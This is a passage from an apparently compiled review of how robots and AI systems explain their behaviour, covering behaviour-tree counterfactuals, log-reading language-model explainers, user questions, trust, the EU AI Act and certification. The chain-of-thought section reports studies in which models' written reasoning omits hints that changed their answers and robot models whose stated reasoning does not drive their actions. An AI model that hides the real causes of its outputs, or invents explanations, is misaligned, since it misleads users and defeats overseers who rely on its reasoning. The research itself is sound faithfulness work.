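Winikoff then showed 104 people descriptions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone in six situations. Participants preferred the contrastive answer in two, the full answer in two, and neither in the other two. In one situation where the contrastive answer failed, it explained why the robot turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn. This would have seemed odd to anyone who had not thought of tossing it. Winikoff recommends letting users state the alternative themselves.

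### Counterfactuals over behaviour trees

Many robots use a behaviour tree instead of a BDI program. A behaviour tree is a control program structured as a branching diagram, which the robot runs through repeatedly from the top. The ends of the branches are conditions to check and actions to perform. Each one returns success or failure, and an action can also return that it is still running. The junctions above them determine what the robot tries next. A "sequence" junction runs its branches from left to right and stops if one fails. A "fallback" junction runs its branches in the same order until one succeeds or is still running.

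Suppose Rose's robot had a fallback with two branches. The first is a sequence that checks whether someone has fallen and then calls for help. The second sends the robot back and forth between rooms. If the check detects no fall, the sequence fails and the robot keeps moving. An engineer could see this from the diagram, but Rose's family probably could not.

Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, answer questions of the form "why A and not B?" by testing what would have led to B. Their method has three stages:

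1. While the robot runs, it records every change in its data, the result of each condition and action, and the choices it makes.
2. A program builds a causal model, which is a network showing what affects what. It works out some of the links from the shape of the tree. The designers supply the others, such as which data each action uses and how a person's attention affects their engagement.
3. When someone asks a question, the program restores the recorded values from that moment. It changes one value at a time, among those that could have affected A, and recalculates the result. If the result changes to B, the original value is a reason for A. If no single change is enough, the program tries pairs, then larger combinations up to a set limit.

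In one example, a robot runs a memory exercise in which a person repeats a sequence of symbols. The person gets it wrong and the robot ends the exercise. A caregiver asks why the robot did not repeat the sequence. The answer is that the person's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower. This is a counterfactual explanation because it includes what would have happened under different conditions.

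Rose's family could use the same method to learn that the robot kept moving because it had not detected a fall, and that it would have called for help if it had. If they asked why it had not detected the fall, the program could trace this to the lost connection, but only if the designers had included the connection in the causal model.

Love and colleagues tested the method by changing one value at the start of a simulated run and comparing the robot's behaviour with an unchanged run. They asked about the first difference and checked whether the reasons given included the changed value. With randomly generated trees, 687 of 1,800 changes affected behaviour, and the method found the cause every time, in less than 0.4 seconds. They repeated the test on a simulated version of the memory exercise, which had a tree of 33 nodes and 26 variables, and 196 of 200 changes affected behaviour. The method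 again found every cause, within 1.3 seconds, whereas the better of two small language models found the cause in about half of cases.

The perfect score is impressive, but it means only that the right reason was somewhere in the answer. For the memory exercise, the program gave an average of about ten alternative explanations and sometimes as many as 37, so someone still has to decide which of them to tell the user. The causal model of the exercise also followed the same rules as the simulation, so the test could not show what happens when designers misunderstand the person or the surroundings. Frustration is also much harder to measure in a real person than in a simulation.

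The method also assumes that the same inputs always produce the same result, which is often untrue of real robots with noisy sensors and unreliable grippers. Love and colleagues say this is probably its biggest limitation. They have not yet tested the explanations on users.

### Contrastive explanations of planned paths

Once a robot has decided to go to the kitchen, a motion planner computes the path. It searches for a movement that avoids collisions, respects the limits of the robot's joints and minimizes a quantity such as time or effort. The result is a list of positions that doesn't include the reasons for them.

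Brandão, Canal and colleagues, in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, built two planners that can explain why they chose path A and not path B. The user specifies B by marking a few points along it. If B is impossible, for example because the robot would hit something, one of the planners finds a similar path that is possible and asks whether the user meant that. It then compares the two paths by the planner's own criterion. The explanation is either that A was better or that the planner missed a better path because it began its search in the wrong place.

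The other planner keeps improving its path until its time runs out. In one simulation, it had 10 seconds to plan a route to a shelf, and the user asked why the robot did not go round the left of the table. The program reran the search for longer and found such a route after about 30 seconds, so it could explain that the planner had not had enough time. Three of the roboticists who read this explanation wanted to know why that route took longer to find.

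The 29 participants all had experience of motion planning, and their median satisfaction with each type of explanation was 6 out of 7. They gave their usual planners a 4 for explaining failures. But asking the questions takes some skill, because marking points means setting the positions of the robot's joints. Rose would probably be unable to do that from her kitchen.

### Neural networks without explicit reasons

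These explanations are faithful because the reasons they give are parts of the program that produced the behaviour. The robot lifted the rubble because a guard was true, and the trace records that guard. A neural network trained end to end, from camera images to movements, has no guards or plans to look up. Its trace could include every number inside the network and still not contain a reason a person could read.

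Many newer robots use such networks, including vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction in words and produce movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes their inner workings as largely a black box. In *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026) sorted the internal states of one such model into groups and attached human-readable concepts to them. This can show what kinds of information the model represents, but not why the robot acted as it did. Methods from language models are also hard to transfer. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that many of them interpret a model's internal states by connecting them to words, while these robot models produce movements.

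Some models do put part of their reasoning into words. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes how RT-H and π0.5 write a description of the next movement or subtask and then use it to choose their actions. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) treats such intermediate instructions as a natural source of explanations, and a trace could include them. If the robot wrote "pick up the cup" before reaching for it, a why function could report that, but it could not look up why the network wrote those words or check that the movement followed from them.

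## Explanations written by language models, and whether they are true

A why function that searches a trace can answer only the kinds of question its programmers prepared for, but a language model can read a robot's log and answer almost any question in ordinary words. Rose could ask about the alarm, the battery or what happened last Tuesday, and then ask what the answer meant. But the model can write an equally fluent answer when the log does not contain the information she asked for.

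### From the log to the answer

In most of these systems, the robot's programs write messages to a log as they run. When someone asks a question, a search program picks the passages that seem relevant, since the whole log may be too long for a language model to process. Often it converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The language model then receives the question and these passages and writes the answer.

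Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, built a simple system in which a language model explains the actions of a kitchen robot and of a hospital robot that alerts nurses if it finds a patient on the floor. They give the model a description of the robot and a list of what the robot has done in the past five minutes, and tell the model to answer as if it were the robot. The model can shorten an explanation if the user has heard part of it before.

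The researchers were studying how much detail to give, so they assumed that the extract from the log contained the cause. In practice, finding the cause is the difficult part. A five-minute extract from the log of Rose's robot might not have included its connection problems.

### Missing causes, wrong passages and invented answers

Some faults never appear in a robot's log, so *ROS Help Desk* (Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana, 2025) uses a program to check the robot's camera and laser scanner directly for missing or blank data. The tool is for robots that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), open-source software that runs in some form on an estimated 55% of the commercial robots shipped in 2024.

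The researchers tested the tool on a simulated wheeled robot by delaying, dropping or corrupting its sensor data and by shutting down one of its programs. The tool detected all seven kinds of fault. Its reports identified the type of error, such as delayed data, 89% of the time. They scored 69% for analysing possible causes but only 18% for identifying the true one, and zero for all three camera faults. Another language model awarded these scores for causes. The test was harsh because the true cause was the researchers' tampering, but a user may well mistake a possible cause for an established one.

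A search can also return the wrong passage, because the passage that most resembles the question may not contain the cause. If Rose's family asked "why didn't you call for help?", messages about earlier calls would probably resemble the question more than an entry about a lost wireless connection would.

A model that receives the wrong passages, or none, may invent a plausible explanation. It might tell the family that a chair had blocked the robot's view. This would be a confabulation, a fluent explanation with no basis in what the system did, and the family could not tell that from the wording.

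An answer can match the log and still omit the real cause, because the log may not contain it. Suppose the log recorded only that the robot had detected no fall. The answer "I did not detect a fall" would match the log but leave out the lost connection. The model might guess the lost connection correctly, because wireless faults are common, but nobody could confirm the guess from the log. A person or program can check an answer against the log at any time, but the log contains the cause only if the designers chose to record the relevant data, and a better language model cannot change what was recorded.

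### HEXAR's specialised explainers

*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gives each of a robot's five software modules its own explainer, suited to that module. The robot is a TIAGo that fetches objects, delivers messages and talks to people in a studio flat.

| Module | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the user's instruction, the plan and the status of each step |
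| Navigation | A language model reads the navigation log, without its repetitive entries, and a list of typical faults |
| Asking people for help | A causal model finds what would have changed the result, and a language model puts this into words |
| Speech | A fixed sentence reports that the robot ran out of time to finish speaking |
| Pizza recommender | A statistical method finds the ingredient that most influenced the choice |

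A selector checks the robot's latest plan before passing each question to one explainer. If the plan was invalid or one of its steps failed, the selector chooses the explainer for the module involved, so even a vague question such as "What happened?" can reach the right one. Otherwise, a language model chooses an explainer based on the wording of the question.

The researchers created 20 situations that might need explaining. For example, they blocked the robot's path, left it plugged into its charger, or gave it a faulty plan. They ran each situation with three versions of the user's instruction and asked three questions about each run, which gave 180 variations.

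The researchers compared HEXAR with two simpler systems that had the same information. One gave all the logs to a single language model. The other ran all five explainers and had a language model combine their answers. Three of the researchers marked the answers without knowing which system had produced them.

| Measure | HEXAR | All five explainers | Single language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer contained the root cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
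| Answer contained a false statement | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Root cause and no false statement | 93% | 67% | 66% |
| Average running time | 1.73 seconds | 10.05 seconds | 7.86 seconds |

The system with all five explainers usually found the cause but often added something false. In one test, the robot could not move because it was charging. HEXAR gave only that reason. The system with all five explainers gave it too, but added that the robot's plan had been wrong because the robot had not gone to the kitchen first to pick up the coffee. There was nothing wrong with the plan. Most of this system's false statements came from the planner's explainer, which tended to find faults in the plan when the problem was elsewhere. Language models seem prone to inventing a fault when asked about a module that has worked properly.

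HEXAR's selector chose the right explainer in 179 of the 180 cases. In the other case, the planner had left out a trip to the living room to deliver a book, and someone asked why the robot had not gone there. The selector sent the question to the navigation explainer, which replied, "I do not have enough information to answer this question." For a user like Rose, this failure is much better than a confident but false explanation, such as that a door was blocked.

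The results are strong, but the researchers tested the explainers on the kinds of problem they had built them for. Each situation had one main cause in one module, and in many the robot had already marked a step as failed. Choosing a single explainer could be a weakness if a fault, such as one in the wireless network, affected several modules but belonged to none of them. The single language model also did about as well as HEXAR on the simpler modules, and had most difficulty with the module for asking people for help, where HEXAR used a causal model.

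### Explanations grounded in an ontology

A language model has less opportunity to invent facts if another program establishes them and the model only writes the wording. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, using an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things a robot knows about and how they are related. In 18 recorded runs, a person and a robot arm inspected trays of 12 solid-state drive cases. When the robot was unsure whether a case was damaged, it left the case for the person to check.

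For each run, the researchers extracted the number of inspections, the total time and the number of times the robot was unsure, which they called the "cost". They stored these values as statements in a fixed form and applied logical rules to them. One rule labelled a run "cheaper" than another if its cost was lower. Another labelled a run "typical" if each of its three values fell within the narrowest range that covered at least 68% of the runs. To compare two runs, a program retrieved the statements about both and joined them with words such as "and" and "while".

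Every claim in the resulting text corresponds to a statement in the robot's knowledge base, which makes the text easy to check, but it is almost unreadable. The most detailed versions averaged 1,789 words, or about 12 minutes read aloud. The researchers therefore told a language model to make each text shorter and simpler without changing its meaning. Across all 153 pairs of runs, this cut the most detailed texts to an average of 132 words and raised their score on a standard readability formula from 48 to 85 (higher is easier).

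The evidence that the rewrites kept the meaning is weaker. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in the original and the rewrite, leaving out very common words. Average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. But this measure ignores word order, so "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" would score as identical even though they contradict each other. The researchers also read the rewrites for major problems but, unlike the HEXAR team, did not count false statements. They found one 941-word rewrite that was much harder to read than the original.

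The rewrites can also be accurate without explaining much. A worker could learn that one run cost more than another because the robot was unsure three times, but not why it was unsure, since the knowledge base did not contain the reason.

### Free text and fixed sentences

A fixed sentence, or template, is much easier to verify than free text. HEXAR's speech explainer can report only one kind of failure, but a tester can read its sentence once and then check that it appears only when the robot has run out of time. The phrases in a trace-based why-button have the same advantage. With free text, a tester can only sample the answers, and a later question might produce an error that no sample contained.

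But templates only work for questions that someone anticipated. Rose is unlikely to know which questions those are or how to phrase them, and a template cannot clarify an answer she does not understand. Free text can also be adapted to a request. When the researchers asked the ontology system for shorter explanations, it cut the most detailed ones from 121 words to 61 on average, but this also made them less similar to the original statements.

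It seems best to have a checkable program find the cause and a language model word the explanation and answer follow-up questions, as HEXAR does when the robot has asked someone for help. The robot can keep the program's original statement so that anyone who doubts the model's wording can check it. For the few questions where a false answer could be dangerous, such as why an alarm did not go off, a fixed sentence is probably better, even though it is less flexible.

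### Reasons given by neural networks

In HEXAR and the ontology system, a language model describes events that other programs have recorded. But when a neural network writes out its own reasoning before it answers or acts (a "chain of thought"), something other than that reasoning may have determined its output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as a correct, simplified account of the causes of a model's output. A faithful explanation can contain mistaken reasoning, as long as the model did use that reasoning to reach its output.

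One way to test whether a model's explanation is true is to plant a hint in the question. In 2025 Anthropic gave its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 questions that came with a hint about the answer. When the models used the hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, as Young notes in *Lie to Me* (2026).

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed their answer, the models mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. These figures are approximate, because different ways of judging the same responses gave rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

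A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress this information, although the final answers may also omit it because they are shorter. Either way, a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

A model's written reasoning can also look complete when the model did not use it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes between text that contains enough information to reach the answer and text that the model needed to reach it. Researchers can test whether the model needed the text by editing it and seeing whether the output changes.

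Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models that describe their reasoning and then plan a car's path. They kept the camera images the same but changed the reasoning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". They measured how much more this moved the path than merely rewording the reasoning did, and compared the difference with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

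For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text had on average about 3% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler had about 16%. These two models seem to depend on having some text in that position, but its meaning makes little difference. Meaning mattered more for a third model, Alpamayo-1.5, where changing it had 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

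The researchers also checked whether each car's planned path went in the direction the model had stated. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155, no better than a coin toss. The measure is rough, since a car that nudges right on a left-hand bend may still end up further left. AutoVLA's text predicts its path well, but changing the text hardly changes the path, so both probably depend on something else, such as the camera images. A passenger could use the text to find out what the car was about to do, but not to learn why it was doing it.

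In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that better reasoning improved Alpamayo's driving. They trained a separate program to spot reasoning that was likely to be wrong and steer the model towards better reasoning. The share of correct reasoning rose from 76% to 90%, and the collision rate in 300 difficult simulated scenes fell from 15.3% to 10.7%.

The same method corrected much of the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, but the arm's success rate stayed between 78% and 79%. Without the corrections, when the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved the right way 9.0% of the time, moved the wrong way 14.9% of the time, and hardly moved the rest of the time. Some of the cases where it hardly moved may be harmless, because the gripper might already have been closed or the arm might still have been on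 its way to the object, but the movements in the wrong direction are less likely to be harmless. In a smaller test, replacing the reasoning with gibberish did not significantly change the success rate.

Yet *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) showed that reasoning can control the same model. The researchers gave the model instructions that named the wrong object, such as "turn on the cream cheese box" instead of "turn on the stove". They then replaced its reasoning with what it would have written given the correct instruction. This raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points, but left it 38 points below normal.

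The two results are compatible. Trinh and colleagues used ten tasks in a single scene, where the camera image could not reveal the goal, so the model could learn it only from the inserted reasoning. In the tests by Karnik and colleagues, the instructions were correct and the model could do the tasks without its reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar pattern in research on language models. The models' reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to do the task, but a model may also keep writing out reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. A manufacturer that tests a robot's explanations on hard tasks therefore cannot assume that they are also faithful on easy ones.

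Training can make a model's stated reasons more consistent. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, examined 200 driving scenes and found that ordinary training often improved a model's path even when its reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a driving model with a critic, a second model that scored whether the description matched the image, whether each step followed from the one before, and whether the path carried out the decision. Their measure of faithfulness was 18% higher than with training for accurate paths alone, and 4% higher than with an existing method that rewarded agreement between reasoning and action. But the critic can detect only inconsistencies, and Foutter and colleagues point out that a model could pass every check and still compute its path without using the reasoning.

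## What users ask robots, and how explanations affect trust

In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions from them. Fewer than one in ten was a why-question, which is evidence against the assumption behind the why-button that people mostly want to know why a robot did something.

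The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person watched four or five videos from a set of 15 and read two of seven written reports. The videos were demonstrations by robotics companies and laboratories, cut to an average of 35 seconds. They showed robots doing chores such as folding shirts, making tea or feeding a cat. Each report listed what a robot had done while its owner was out. A few reports included a failure, such as a broken plate.

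After each video or report, participants wrote two questions about the robot's behaviour in that scene and two more that a robot like it should be able to answer. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to get an answer to each question. One researcher sorted the questions into 12 categories. A second person sorted a sample of 96 and agreed with the first on 79% of them.

| Category | Share of questions | Example from a participant |
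|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" |
| Abilities | 12.6% | "Can you do that faster?" |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" |
| Why | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" |
| State of the surroundings | 8.1% | "What items do we have to make a meal?" |
| Time | 6.5% | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" |
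| How the robot knew something | 6.4% | "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?" |
| Beliefs, opinions and feelings | 6.2% | "Did you enjoy the task?" |
| Possible problems | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |
| How the robot decided | 5.4% | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" |
| Future actions | 4.3% | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" |
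| Technical details | 2.7% | "Do you need to be charged?" |

### Which questions mattered most

Questions about possible problems were uncommon but had the highest average importance rating, 4.01 out of 5. These included "what if?" questions and questions about how the robot makes sure it does a task correctly. Why-questions averaged 3.58, the second-lowest score, just above questions about the robot's beliefs and feelings (3.53).

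The gap of 0.43 between possible problems and why-questions is statistically significant (p = 0.0007) but modest. It is smaller than the variation in how highly different participants rated questions overall (a standard deviation of 0.58). Every category averaged above 3.5, so participants did want robots to answer why-questions. Participants rated only the questions they had written themselves, and none had to choose between a why-button and a what-if function.

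The 76 participants with little experience of robots asked more about simple facts than the 24 with more experience. Details of what the robot did made up 23.3% of the less experienced group's questions, compared with 15.7% for the experienced group, and the state of the surroundings made up 9.8%, compared with 3.1%. The experienced group asked more about possible problems, by 4.6 percentage points, and about how the robot made decisions, by 3.5 points. Someone like Rose would benefit greatly from asking what happens if the wireless network fails but may be less likely to think of it, so her robot should probably tell her without being asked.

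### What the clips could not show

Participants in the study did not live with a robot, and they saw each robot do each task only once. Questions about a robot's abilities probably become rarer once its owner knows what it can do. After a year, people might ask mainly about departures from its routine. Gebellí and colleagues made their system shorten repeated explanations for such long-term users. It also estimates how much each person has forgotten since the last explanation. They tested it only on simulated conversations, so it is not yet clear whether real users would find this helpful.

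Most of the scenes also went smoothly, so people had little reason to ask "why did you do that?" Wang and colleagues based their survey of robot explanations on the hypothesis that people want an explanation more when a robot surprises them. If that is right, why-questions would be more common and more important after something went wrong. Wachowiak and colleagues want to add videos of robots making errors or breaking social norms.

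People's questions also depended on how they learned about the robot. Questions about the details of what it did made up 36% of the total after written reports but only 16% after videos, which had already shown those details. Participants were 32 on average, and most came from Western or English-speaking countries, so the results may not apply well to frail elderly people who live alone.

### What a robot would need in order to answer

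A function that answered only why-questions would have covered about a tenth of the dataset. A trace of the robot's reasoning that records where beliefs came from and which plans were available can also help with many questions about how the robot knew or decided something, which would bring the total to about 22%. The trace also lists the robot's actions, so a simple search could answer many of the questions in the largest category.

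Other questions require data that a reasoning trace may not contain. A robot needs a record of its surroundings to tell someone whether there is any milk left, and it may have to go and look. It needs a list of its abilities, or a program that predicts them, to say whether it can wash the curtains. To judge how well a task went, it needs to know what the user expected and how it usually performs.

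There were also 38 questions about the robot's emotions. An honest answer to "did you enjoy the task?" would presumably disappoint some people, but in a UK AI Security Institute survey, 61% of respondents thought it wrong for a chatbot to express emotions and 19% thought it acceptable.

The ratings support putting more effort into answering "what would you do if...?", which IEEE 7001 already places a level above the why function. This function is harder to build because the robot has to work out what it would do in a situation that has not happened. A trace cannot show this, although dry runs of the robot's plans might. Only 77 of the questions were of this kind, but a wrong belief about what the robot would do in an emergency could harm Rose far more than not knowing why it cleaned the bathroom first.

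### Whether people understand a robot better when they see its decisions

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested a display that showed a robot's priorities as it moved around. The small tracked robot searched an enclosed pen for people. Its program had six drives, such as avoiding obstacles, detecting humans and sleeping to save its battery, and the display highlighted the active ones. The researchers did not explain the display to the people watching.

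In one test, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, about half of them with the display. In another, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself, with the display either on or off. Participants then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher who did not know which group each person was in scored the descriptions out of 6 for accuracy.

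| Test and measure | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Video: average accuracy (out of 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Video: said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% |
| Live robot: average accuracy (out of 6) | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Live robot: said they understood the robot's objective | 50% | 89% |

The display improved accuracy by about 0.9 standard deviations in both tests, a large effect for something so simple, but the average score with it was not much more than half the available marks. Some people with science or engineering degrees thought the robot was making a 3D map or looking for certain colours.

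People's sense of whether they understood the robot did not reliably match these scores. In the video test, the display made people's descriptions much more accurate but did not significantly change how many said they understood the robot's objective. In the live test, nearly everyone who saw the display said they understood, including some who had little idea what the robot was doing.

Speech may work as well as a screen. In Wortham and Rogers's *The Muttering Robot*, the robot announced its decisions aloud, which improved understanding by a similar amount. *Using Other Minds* reports that visual and spoken versions also helped in larger, international samples. A spoken version would suit Rose, who is unlikely to carry a screen around her flat, though a robot that talks constantly could become tiresome.

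### Feeling informed and predicting what the robot will do

To decide whether to rely on a robot, Rose needs to predict what it will do next, which is harder than describing what it has just done. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after reading its explanations but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases. Similarly, psychologists had already found that people believe they know how everyday objects such as a zip or a bicycle work until someone asks them to explain it in detail.

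Many studies of robot explanations rely on what people say about their own understanding and trust. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), people shared control of a robot that communicated its plan visually or through sound. They rated the visual version higher for both understanding and trust (p = 0.001 for each). These ratings seem to conflict with the results for the muttering robot, but the two experiments used different robots and measured different things. People may prefer to see a plan even when hearing it would inform them just as well.

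*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three designs for explaining how a robot avoids obstacles. Participants tended to prefer the design that balanced detail with clarity. That design scored higher than one of the alternatives for completeness, sufficient detail, appropriate information and dependability, but only the difference in completeness remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (adjusted p = 0.046). In his study of a pancake robot and a rescue drone, Winikoff measured trust by asking people after each situation how far they agreed with the statement "I trust the autonomous system".

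Such ratings are useful to a manufacturer because people may stop using a robot they find confusing, but the ratings cannot show whether someone would predict the robot's behaviour correctly. A more direct test would be to describe a situation to Rose, such as a fall while the wireless hub is unplugged, ask her what the robot would do, and compare her answer with what it does. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) notes that robots' explanations sometimes fail to improve understanding or decisions, though explanations at several levels of detail have helped people in other work.

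### When explanations lead to over-reliance

Winfield and colleagues hope that explanations will both build and calibrate users' confidence, so that people rely on a robot when it is right and not when it is wrong. Most recent evidence comes from studies of AI assistants that answer questions or make predictions, not from studies of robots, and it suggests that explanations build confidence much more easily than they calibrate it.

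*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) began with a study of 16 people who used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and in nine of those the participant submitted that answer. Their average confidence in these wrong answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than when they accepted a correct one (5.97). Participants then tried the tasks again with follow-up requests, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation, but changed their answer in only three of 47 cases.

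The researchers then ran a larger experiment, whose design and analysis they had registered in advance. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from an invented assistant that was right half the time. Only some of its responses came with an explanation. Explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and more confident in their own answers.

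*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a weaker effect among 320 people who made predictions with help from an AI. Those who saw a neutral explanation followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction, but they were no more accurate. The type of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. Wording meant to be extremely persuasive did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

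AI advice can mislead people even when it comes without an explanation. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged teaching situations, some of them with suggestions from an AI. When the AI gave a wrong label with no explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 76%. People who worked without the AI made significantly fewer errors on the same questions. Expertise protected the tutors somewhat, but the difference between tutors and the public was not significant when the AI gave its reasoning without highlighting parts of the text.

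*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and do not evaluate its content. It cites an experiment in which people handled an AI's mistakes best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A manufacturer that chose the explanations its customers rated highest could therefore increase over-reliance. The paper recommends making users check the AI's advice, for example by asking them why it might be wrong before they accept it.

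Explanations can still help, depending on their content. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with an AI, and explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The paper also cites earlier findings that explanations help when they reveal where and why an AI might fail. In the small ChatGPT study, participants overcame a wrong answer 11 times, and in seven of those cases they had checked the sources.

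Explanations seem to help most when they give people something to check or describe a limitation. Rose would probably gain more from "I cannot detect a fall when the wireless network is down" than from a fluent account of how her robot recognises falls. But none of these experiments involved living with a robot. Someone who does will see some of its mistakes, such as a dropped cup, and may learn from them, but may not notice a broken fall alarm until someone falls.

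### The right to an explanation under the EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made about them. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on output from a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services among the areas where these systems operate.

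A person affected by a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in it and of the decision's main elements. According to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation that used the system must provide the explanation, not its developer. The right does not cover AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply.

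The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it may be of little use before 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates to 27 July 2026 an amendment that postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. The text from the Council of the European Union (2026) does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, but it does postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Without those rules, it is doubtful whether anyone could enforce the right. The text also postpones the developer's duty to give organisations the information they would need to write an explanation.

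Some people may have to wait longer, because the amended Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

Suppose Rose's local council used a high-risk AI system to help decide whether she qualified for care at home, and turned her down. Under Article 86, she could ask the council what part the AI had played and what the decision was based on. The council would have to answer her itself, and its answer might include what its staff did with the AI's output. A why-interface could supply some of the material for that answer, but it explains only what the machine did.

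Article 86 would not give Rose a right to know why her own robot had not called for help. No organisation had made a decision about her. The Act requires deployers to give the explanation, and its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI privately, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* shows. The 2026 amendment also moved AI in machinery, which would include many robots, out of most of the Act's direct requirements. The European Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028, but the Council of the European Union does not list Article 86 among the provisions those requirements must reflect.

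## What certification agencies examine before a system is used

Before anyone depends on a robot, a certifier has to judge everything it might do, not just the single event that users and accident investigators ask about. Rose's family wants to know why no alarm went out on a particular afternoon, but the agency that approved her robot needed to know whether it could ever fail to send one. A trace of the robot's reasoning cannot settle that, because it covers only past events. Certifiers rely mostly on documents and tests, and for some kinds of software they can ask for a mathematical proof.

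### Verification and validation

Winfield and colleagues sum up verification as the question "is this system right?" and validation as "is this the right system?" Suppose the specification for Rose's robot required an alarm within 30 seconds of a signal from the fall sensors, and the robot managed this in every test. It would pass verification but fail validation, because a frail person who lives alone also needs an alarm when the wireless hub breaks down, and the specification didn't require one.

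Each kind of evidence has its own blind spot:

| Evidence | What a certifier can learn from it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the robot should do, for whom and where | Needs that nobody thought of |
| Test results | How the robot behaved in the situations tested | All other situations |
| Simulation model | How the robot would probably behave in thousands of situations, including dangerous ones | Differences between the model and the real robot |
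| Source code | How the program handles each case, including rare ones | Faults in sensors, motors and trained networks |
| Training-data records | Which people, places and conditions the data covered | What the network learned from the data |

A certifier learns most by comparing these materials. If a robot's camera system was trained only on pictures of people standing up, for example, the certifier can ask for tests with people lying on the floor. Simulations need particular care because they can repeat the designers' mistakes. If the simulated camera never misses a person, a million simulated encounters provide no evidence about how often the real camera does. The certifiers' levels in IEEE 7001 grade how much of this material a manufacturer supplies, but not whether it shows that the robot is safe.

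### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The manufacturer must explain to the certifier why its tests were the right ones, rather than only supplying the results. It starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until a test, calculation or proof can support each of them. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988 killed 167 people.

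A robot's stated use matters as much as the safety argument, because a safety case for a robot in a hospital with level floors does not cover the same robot in a flat with thick rugs and a cat.

### A worked example: the robot stops before touching a person

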